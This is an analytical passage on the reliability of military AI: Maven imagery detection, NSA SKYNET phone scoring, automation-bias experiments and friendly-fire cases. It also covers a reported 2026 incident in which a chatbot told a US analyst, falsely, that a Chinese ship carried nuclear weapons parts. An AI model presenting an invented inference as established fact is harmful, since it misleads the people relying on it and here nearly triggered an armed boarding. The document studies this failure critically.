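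Early users had a worse experience than that number suggests. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Manson about the algorithms that the project sent to an American base in Somalia. The software judged each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered as the model detected it in one frame and missed it in the next. It also "was picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again after a Maven specialist joined them and adjusted the display, and the algorithm eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. A single accuracy figure is a poor guide because 80 percent is compatible with both many useless boxes and a valuable find.

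The most informative figures come from a test with satellite images by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI-assisted targeting, described the recent test to Air & Space Forces Magazine and others in October 2021. The algorithm alone had a precision of 44 percent, and human analysts alone had about 85 percent. Analysts who used the algorithm to decide where to look had more than 95 percent. They also took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes, because they no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery themselves.

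If O'Callaghan used "precision" in its technical sense, the share of flags that are correct, then more than half of the algorithm's own flags were wrong. Precision also depends on the base rate, so if targets were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, it would fall from 44 to about 7 percent. The published account does not give the type of target, the number of images or the share of targets missed, or describe the terrain, which could make a large difference. In the corps' first experiment of this series, in late 2020, the algorithm only had to find an inflatable tank in the open on an Army base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

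These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Current models are probably better, and Maven now has far more data, but Manson's account of more recent tests is mixed. She told Bateman that algorithms trained on a large collection of Pacific imagery could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that automatic recognition on board drones had not been successful.

### SKYNET

SKYNET, a National Security Agency (NSA) program that scored Pakistani phone records, is a rare real case in which the features, error rates and population size are all public. In 2015 the news site The Intercept published documents about it that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. One of them, the NSA slide presentation *SKYNET* (2012), describes how a team searched for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

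The team started with the phones of seven known couriers. It used call and location records to calculate 80 features for each phone, including how many cell towers it had used and how many calls it received each day. Couriers travelled more than typical phone users. Other warning signs were frequent handset changes and only receiving calls, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*.

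The team tested the method by withholding each of the seven couriers' phones in turn, training the model on the other six together with ordinary phones, and checking whether the withheld phone scored high. It used 100,000 randomly chosen phones as the comparison group and assumed that none belonged to a target. With the threshold set to catch half of the couriers, a simple comparison with the average courier flagged at least 20 percent of ordinary phones. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, flagged 0.18 percent. When the team added phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" to the training data, that share fell to 0.008 percent.

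The NSA then ran the classifiers on about 55 million phones. At that scale, a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent produces 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 percent produces 4,400. Nobody has published the true number of couriers. If there were 100, the better model would have caught 50 of them and raised about 4,400 false alarms, so about 1 percent of its flags would have been right. For half of its flags to be right, there would have to have been about 8,800 couriers in Pakistan.

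Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and other articles reported that the program might have mislabelled 99,000 people. That figure follows from the test results, but there is no evidence that the NSA ever drew up such a list. The slides focus on the phones with the highest scores, which amounts to a much stricter threshold. Of the top 500 phones, 21 belonged to people already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected from a random selection. The ranking therefore carried some information, but the result does not show how many of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers. If the 21 included phones from the training data, the result overstates the model's success.

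Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, was one of the people near the top. His phone had the highest score of any that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has denied "absolutely", according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas for his reporting. A journalist who does that may well move and use his phone much as a courier would, and none of the behaviours described in the slides would distinguish the two.

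Patrick Ball, the research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected mainly to the NSA's reliance on seven known couriers to train and test its model. He said the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had tested the model on the same records it trained on. The slides show that the team withheld each phone from training before testing the model on it, which answers that part of his criticism. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports that he considered the random forest a good method but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and that objection still holds. With only seven cases, the estimated sensitivity of about half is very imprecise. If a model finds four of seven, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere between 18 and 90 percent. All seven were also couriers the NSA had already found, and those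 who had escaped notice may have behaved differently.

Defenders of the program replied that its flags were only leads. Jim Treinen, a security researcher at the company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely advisory and that he expected, or at least hoped, that human analysts made the final decisions. That is plausible, and the slides call the results preliminary. But the NSA has not explained how it used the scores, and a lead can still harm someone. Privacy SOS quotes The Intercept's finding that the US government put Zaidan on a watch list of suspected terrorists. It is unclear whether the listing or the score came first.

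### When a flag only starts a check

The defence of SKYNET is a good one and applies to classifiers in general. A wrong flag does little damage if it only leads an analyst to open a file. In the cargo example, one person spending ten minutes on each of the 100,000 records would need about eight years of full-time work. The 1,009 flagged records would take about a month and include, on average, 9.5 of the 10 weapons shipments. For this purpose the classifier is excellent, even though more than 99 percent of its flags are wrong. O'Callaghan's test supports this view, because an algorithm that did far worse than people when used alone made them faster and more accurate.

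That defence works only if the analyst has information that the score did not already use, such as a photograph of the cargo or a call to the port. Someone who looks again at the same route and the same silent transmitter will find the same reasons for suspicion. An independent second check can greatly raise the share of flags that are correct, but checking flagged records will not recover the shipments that the classifier missed.

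Checking also takes time. According to the Army Times headline, small teams might probe 1,000 targets per hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. Organisations can also reduce the checks later without changing the software. Probasco and colleagues cite reporting that Israel used Lavender and Gospel with extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards.

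Finally, the other side will see some checks as actions. The freighter's crew will not know that an analyst ordered another satellite photograph, but if the navy boards every flagged ship to check it, it will send armed sailors onto about 105 innocent vessels for every one that carries weapons.

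## Language models and the false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false claim about its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulated in the US military had warned that the ship, which was in the region, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. A chatbot had supplied this false conclusion. Unlike a classifier, which would at least have attached a score to the ship, the chatbot gave its answer as a plain English sentence that an analyst could paste into a document.

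### From the manifest to the boarding teams

The case began with intelligence reporting on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times, which follows CNN's wording closely, the reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific (SOCPAC) in Hawaii. The analyst may therefore have had another office's account of the manifest rather than the manifest itself.

The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked a chatbot about this material. The chatbot combined open-source intelligence (information that anyone can obtain) with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) from government holdings. Its answer was that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.

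The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. UDN's *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截*, a Taiwanese summary of CNN's article, notes that military officials normally trust documents in that format. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the analyst did not notice the error and that commanders treated the report as accurate.

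Preparations went quite far. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a long passage of CNN's text, in which four sources described plans to intercept the vessel. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military planes were already in the air.

Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the boarding.

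Nobody has explained what prompted this late check. If the underlying evidence is routinely reviewed before any boarding, a normal safeguard worked, although only after the planes had taken off. If one officer happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is also no information on what checks the report went through before reaching the people preparing the operation.

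### Four unnamed sources and no official account

Everything publicly known about the case comes from CNN's article, which relies on unnamed sources. One source made the two most quoted statements, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". SOCPAC and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Centcom did not immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators have asked for an inquiry, but their letter cites "a public report" and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination". Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

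The Chinese response came from commentators. Two days after CNN's article, Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quoted Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who wanted the two countries to set up mechanisms to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. He said this would not require them to share algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, recommended checking information against several sources, an old intelligence practice. Neither man offered new facts about the ship. Its owner presumably knows what was on board and could settle part of the question, but the ship's identity is still undisclosed, as Kankan News' *美军被AI假情报误导险突袭中国船* (2026) reported.

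CNN could not identify the cargo, which is the most important missing detail, so nobody outside the government can say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The invented freighter with its forty crates of pumps illustrates the possibilities. If the manifest listed pumps and the chatbot reported warheads, it made the cargo up. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which uranium enrichment plants, food packers and hospitals all use, the chatbot drew a bad inference from a fact that would have made a human analyst curious too. The manifest reporting could also have been ambiguous or wrong from the start. News articles mostly call the error a hallucination, but CNN's more careful wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", fits all three possibilities.

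The chatbot is also unidentified, and CNN could not find out whether it was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* suggests that it may have been GenAI.mil. That seems unlikely, because in September officials were still planning to extend that site's models to secret networks. A chatbot that could draw on secret intercepts was more probably a tool inside a classified network. Otherwise the analyst must have copied secret material into an unclassified program, which would be a serious breach. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so they may be about as reliable as commercial ones.

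Retellings of CNN's article disagree on several points, and some of them contain details that CNN did not report:

- **Who found the error.** CNN wrote "officials", while the Arabic news site Arab48 credited experienced analysts.
- **Where the analyst worked.** CNN's phrase "special operations command analyst" could refer to the national headquarters in Florida or to a regional command. Lianhe Zaobao's *美军误信AI幻觉情报 险拦截中国船只酿冲突* chose the national headquarters, but the senators wrote that SOCPAC distributed the report.
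- **Who made the mistake.** The Straits Times' page summary blames the analyst for misidentifying the material, and its article blames the chatbot.
- **Where the ship was going.** Kankan News says Iran. AFP says that CNN did not specify a destination.
- **What was about to happen.** In Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the planned boarding has become an attack, and TechRadar's headline turns the components into "nuclear arms".
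- **How many people said so.** Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* credits all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the planes, which CNN attributes to two sources each.

Where the analyst worked has some practical importance. If the analyst was outside SOCPAC, two commands handled the manifest data, and the second may not have had easy access to the original document.

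### How a language model arrives at a false statement

NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) gives the usual short explanation of hallucination: a language model generates its answer from patterns in its training data. In more detail, the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes everything in front of it, including the user's question and any attached documents, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

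P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Every term depends on text, so what is in the crates matters only as far as the text in the prompt or the training data reflects it. For most questions, the most likely continuation is also true, because true statements are common in the training data and developers train the model further to give answers that people rate as correct. However, no separate step requires the model to find evidence for a statement before producing it.

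Suppose a model's prompt contains only the freighter's manifest, and its output so far is "The crates contain". It might give "pumps" a probability of 95 percent and "centrifuge parts" almost none. If the prompt also includes an intercepted phone call about an enrichment plant and a user's question about nuclear cargo, the probability of "centrifuge parts" may rise to 40 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the crates. These numbers are invented, but language models do depend on surrounding text in this way, and that dependence accounts for several kinds of error that could have occurred in the Chinese case.

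One source of error is that language models fill gaps in the evidence. A manifest often gives only a short trade description, a weight and a consignee. An analyst wants to know the model of pump and its buyer, and a language model can produce specific, plausible answers to both questions from similar documents it saw in training. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues, mostly researchers at OpenAI, argued that the way developers score their models encourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If tests deducted c points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance p of being right satisfied p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model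 should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. A wrong claim about nuclear weapons in wartime would warrant a far higher penalty.

Models also join facts that do not belong together. The intercepted call and the manifest both mention pumps, but the call does not mention a ship and the manifest does not mention an enrichment plant. Both texts are in the same prompt, and a sentence that links them reads naturally. Human analysts make such links too, and finding them is much of their job, but they usually know when a link is a guess. A reader of the chatbot's answer sees one smooth sentence in which the guessed link looks the same as the documented parts. The Chinese case mixed open and secret material, which created many opportunities for false links.

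Finally, a model tends to follow the premise of the question. The answer to "What is this ship carrying?" can simply be pumps, but "Which items on this manifest could support a nuclear weapons program?" implies that some of them do, so a helpful-sounding answer will name a few. CNN did not publish the analyst's question. But the United States had gone to war over its vow not to let Iran have nuclear weapons, so it would have been natural for the analyst to ask a question with that premise.

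### What search and citations repair

The standard remedy for invented facts is retrieval. Before the model answers, a program searches a collection of documents for the passages that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use a current port register, for example, instead of what it learned in training. Retrieval reduces errors that come from missing or outdated knowledge and lets the program cite the passages so that a reader can check them.

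The search can still return a document about another ship with a similar name, and the model can still misread the right document or wrongly link two genuine ones. The chatbot in the Chinese case evidently had documents to work from, since CNN's sources said that it combined open and secret intelligence, so a lack of sources probably did not cause the false report.

Legal research software is a good test of retrieval because its makers advertised retrieval as a cure for false citations. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools still hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of cases, though GPT-4, a general model without access to the legal databases, did worse, at 43 percent.

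A reader can use a citation to check an answer only if it leads to the right document. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates for individual tools ranging from 37 to 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers.

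Even a genuine citation needs careful checking. For the freighter, an analyst would have to confirm that the cited intercept exists, that it mentions pumps, and that the speaker meant the pumps on this ship. Software can do the first check reliably and help with the second. The third may require knowledge that neither document contains.

### Error rates in summaries and analysis

Summarising is easier than answering from memory because the text contains everything the model needs. In November 2025 Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, published a test in which models summarised more than 7,000 articles, some of them long, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5, added unsupported statements to more than 10 percent of their summaries. Another model graded the summaries, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

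Error rates rise when a model has to find its own sources or combine several. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. In results from October 2025, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, which had serious faults in 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

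In 2025, Belém and colleagues tested five models on a task closer to the analyst's. They gave the models sets of news stories or conversations and asked for a summary of what the documents had in common on one topic. On average, up to 75 percent of the content in a summary was wrong by their strict standard. Many of these errors were generic remarks or failures to follow the instructions, and only some were invented facts. More relevant to the ship, GPT-4o still wrote a summary 44 percent of the time when asked about a topic that the documents did not cover. An analyst who asks about nuclear cargo, wrongly assuming that the reports mention it, may likewise get an answer.

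Language models are hard to test publicly on real intelligence work because the documents are secret. The nearest substitute is cyber threat intelligence, in which analysts read technical reports on hacking campaigns to work out who attacked whom and how. In 2025, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma tested three leading models on 350 such reports. They found that the models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident.

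None of these percentages applies directly to the tool in the Chinese case. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and The Maritime Executive is probably right that newer ones invent less information. A government tool may also have better documents to search than a consumer chatbot. But most of the tests used published text on ordinary subjects, which is easier to interpret than a fragment of an intercepted call.

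A low error rate per statement can still produce many faulty reports. If each statement has a 98 percent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, a report with 20 statements has about a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of containing no errors. About one report in three would contain at least one false statement. Most of these errors would be harmless, such as a wrong port of registry, but a reader could not tell in advance which reports contained dangerous ones.

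Even a low error rate can produce many false claims when a system is used heavily. The Pentagon counted tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil within five months, according to TechRadar. If only one prompt in 100,000 put a serious false claim into an official document, 10 million prompts would produce 100 such claims. CNN's source said the hallucination about the ship was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies, but gave no count. Calculating an error rate would require the number of AI-assisted reports and the number later found to be false, and neither is public.

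### Rewriting an inference as a standard report

The second use of AI looks like the harmless one. Putting existing findings into a set format is clerical work that language models do well, and a standard format helps a busy officer find the location, the time and the main claim at once. But it also changed what readers could see. The text of the report is secret, so an invented version for the freighter has to serve as an illustration:

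| Stage | Wording | What a reader can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | "40 crates, pumps" | What the shipper declared |
| Intercepted call | "The pumps for the hall arrive this month" | Someone expects pumps, and no ship is named |
| Chatbot's answer | "Given the call, the pumps may be intended for an enrichment plant" | A program has guessed at a link, and the reason is visible |
| Standard report | "Vessel is transporting components for a nuclear program. Sources: signals intelligence, shipping records" | An analyst seems to have established a fact from two kinds of source |

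The last row is much more persuasive than the one above it. It leaves out the word "may" and the reasoning behind the guess. The source line is accurate only in that the program did use an intercept and a shipping record; neither contains the claim. A commander would reasonably assume that someone had been overheard on the telephone talking about nuclear parts on this ship.

A rewriting program does this without any further hallucination. The user has asked it to change the form of a text, so it takes the content as given. Standard reports mostly use short declarative sentences, and a model that has learned the style will imitate it. If the template has fields for the claim and its sources but none for "a chatbot connected these", the report omits that information. The model may also fill in a field that would otherwise be empty.

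The real chatbot may have expressed no doubt, in which case the rewriting removed no hedge, but it still removed the context. The analyst could see the question and the answer in a chat window, and could see that a machine had written the answer. The recipients apparently saw none of this, since CNN wrote that officials learned of AI's role only when they dug deeper into the report.

A person writing the report by hand might have made the same mistake, and people have written many false intelligence reports without a chatbot. But a person writing by hand has to choose between "the vessel is transporting" and "the vessel may be transporting", and has a reason to look at the manifest again when filling in the source line. Automatic drafting saves the time spent on that choice and that check. One source told CNN that the technology "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and several veteran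 officials said that it also adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

TechRadar notes that it is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had added its own interpretation. If the analyst took the answer for a summary of existing intelligence, the analyst would have seen no inference to label. A program could help by marking every statement that appears in none of its source documents, but the mark would have to be kept through the second rewriting.

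American intelligence agencies had known about the weakness for years. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the agencies thought of the technology as a "crazy, drunk friend". Commanders who received the report on the ship had no reason to apply that caution, because its standard format made it look like an analyst's work.

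## Why people accept a wrong machine output

The analyst who reported on the Chinese ship knew that the answer came from a chatbot and passed it on anyway. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking because the machine reported nothing.

The definition covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, the software flags the freighter, and the analyst recommends boarding it even though the manifest in the same folder lists pumps. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not report it. For example, the software does not flag a second freighter that carries missile parts, and nobody opens its file, although the manifest would have raised questions. An error of commission usually leaves something to investigate, such as a strike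 or a false report, while an error of omission may leave nothing. This is probably one reason why most known military cases are errors of commission.

### A flight simulator with a fallible assistant

Much of the later research builds on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. The participants were 80 undergraduates, not pilots. Each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed one button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, a computer announced these events and recommended a response.

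Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so the students should have ignored the aid whenever it disagreed with either.

Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one aided student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six.

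The same students nevertheless did better overall than those who worked alone. The middle row of this table follows from the other two by subtraction:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid outperformed those with it only on the events where the aid failed, although the 1999 abstract states the result without this qualification. Using the aid gained students about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. If students reacted the same way to a less reliable aid, it would stop helping on average once it failed on about one event in five.

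The students thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. Excessive trust in the machine does not fit these estimates. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several different mechanisms produce the same behaviour and training does not address all of them. One such mechanism may be that the announcements replaced the students' habit of scanning the gauges. A student who looks only after an announcement will miss an unannounced event, however little he trusts the aid.

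### Reliability, workload and independent information

People are worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people more often failed to catch errors when they used a consistently accurate aid than when they used one whose accuracy varied.

This need not be laziness. Suppose an output has a probability p of being wrong, a check would reveal the error with probability d, and catching it would prevent harm L. A check that costs c is worth making if

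p × d × L > c

If developers cut the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, each check is a tenth as likely to find an error but takes just as long. An analyst who sorts cargo records may sensibly check fewer of them. For an air strike, an error would do so much harm that a check is worthwhile even if only one output in a thousand is wrong. But the analyst loses ten minutes today by checking, whereas other people suffer if the strike hits the wrong building, and the analyst may never learn of it.

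Heavy workloads and time pressure make it harder to check a machine's output and less likely that a check will catch an error. In the simulator, the joystick task ran continuously, so every glance at a gauge took attention away from it. An intelligence officer who has to clear 50 flags before a meeting is in much the same position.

The students, though, could check the aid more easily than most analysts can, because accurate gauges were on the same screen. An analyst who works from a fused map symbol or a chatbot's summary may have no independent view of the data. The information needed to check the output is then in another database, behind another password, or in a language the analyst does not read.

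Common remedies work less well than one might expect. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but it did not reduce how often they missed unannounced events. A plausible reason is that trainees can learn to question a message on the screen, but nothing prompts them to check when a message is missing.

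Professional pilots also accept wrong machine outputs. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-style crews in simulated flights in which the computerised "glass cockpit" equipment failed. Making pilots formally accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar result in hiring. Reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them several separate ratings instead of one overall score did.

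Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. A pilot who expects a fire warning light to accompany a fire message may later report seeing the light even though it never came on. Investigators who have only the operators' recollections can therefore get a false account even when the operators are honest.

### Experiments with aircraft and air strikes

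Experiments with students using joysticks differ greatly from work in a military headquarters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a national-security task, although its participants were also members of the public, about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Then an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but whether the advice was right was random, regardless of the description.

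In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with worse pictures, so the increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

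Some participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so not every switch was automation bias. Participants also had little reason to stand by their first answers. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets, who are not yet officers, at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates rates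 of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The cadets were much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public sample. This skill does not seem to explain their resistance to bad advice, because practice scores did not predict it in the statistical model, and the gap between the groups remained after the model took those scores into account. The reason may be West Point's training, the kind of person who applies to a military academy, or the three years between the two surveys, in which many people first used a chatbot. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers count this as good judgement, which it would be if the label were honest. But the label meant nothing in this experiment, so the result also shows that an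 official assurance can make future officers drop a correct answer.

The paper's other main result is weaker. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that they ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. But the count of rejections appears to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier trials, and about half of that advice was correct. The paper counts 229 rejections, which would be nearly nine in ten of the correct recommendations. Most cadets could identify the aircraft on their own, so many of those counted as rejecting the advice probably agreed with it.

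The best evidence from military personnel counts against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Participants showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. More detailed information closed this gap. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

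This result is valuable because much of the legal writing assumes that officers will defer to the machine. But it concerns how willing people are to approve a strike, not how well they spot a wrong target. An officer can prefer human analysts and still approve most of the machine's mistakes. Extra detail could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. The participants also did not have to clear dozens of real targets during a war, and one reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether they were more careful because researchers were watching.

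*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of higher-ranking officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. Trust is an attitude, however, so measuring it provides little information about errors.

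### The Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and Lavender

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a somewhat narrower account. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a code that civilian aircraft use, but the crew was responsible for identifying it.

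The crew believed that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. One operator reported a military code, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground. Crew members then reported a descent that the system's recordings do not show. The inquiry suggested that stress had led them to fit the data to the attack they expected. The displays made the altitude harder to check, because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, and someone had to compare successive altitudes on a small monitor. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

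During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews accepted wrong machine outputs and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In the first case, according to the British defence ministry's inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they had a poorer picture of the airspace than other units.

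The crew followed their training, which the inquiry found had taught US Army Patriot operators to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a chain of human and machine failures, set off by an error in the decision aid and made easier by an organisation that defaulted to the automatic settings. Neither a general instruction to trust machines more nor one to trust them less would have prevented both shootdowns, because more trust in the machine's data might have saved the airliner, while less might have saved the Tornado.

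The facts about Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as suspected militants, are much more disputed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the main allegation, by the Israeli magazine +972, that early in the Gaza war personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although it made errors as much as 10 percent of the time. The magazine's anonymous sources said the army had measured this error rate by checking a sample of several hundred names by hand. They also said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

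The Israeli army denied this in April 2024, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports that reviews lasted seconds. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they think it more likely that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The army could settle much of this by publishing its review times, but has not.

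If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking a person's sex would catch an error only when the system had flagged a woman, and would miss every man wrongly flagged because of his phone or name. Such short reviews would also have been a choice, because 100 reviewers could together spend ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about 62 hours, less than two working weeks.

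"Automation bias" may be the wrong term for what the sources describe, because officers who know that one name in ten is wrong, and whose superiors accept that, are not fooled by a machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue, in general terms, that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from the organisation and not from the operator's psychology. In that case, better training for the reviewers would change very little.

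### When people reject good advice

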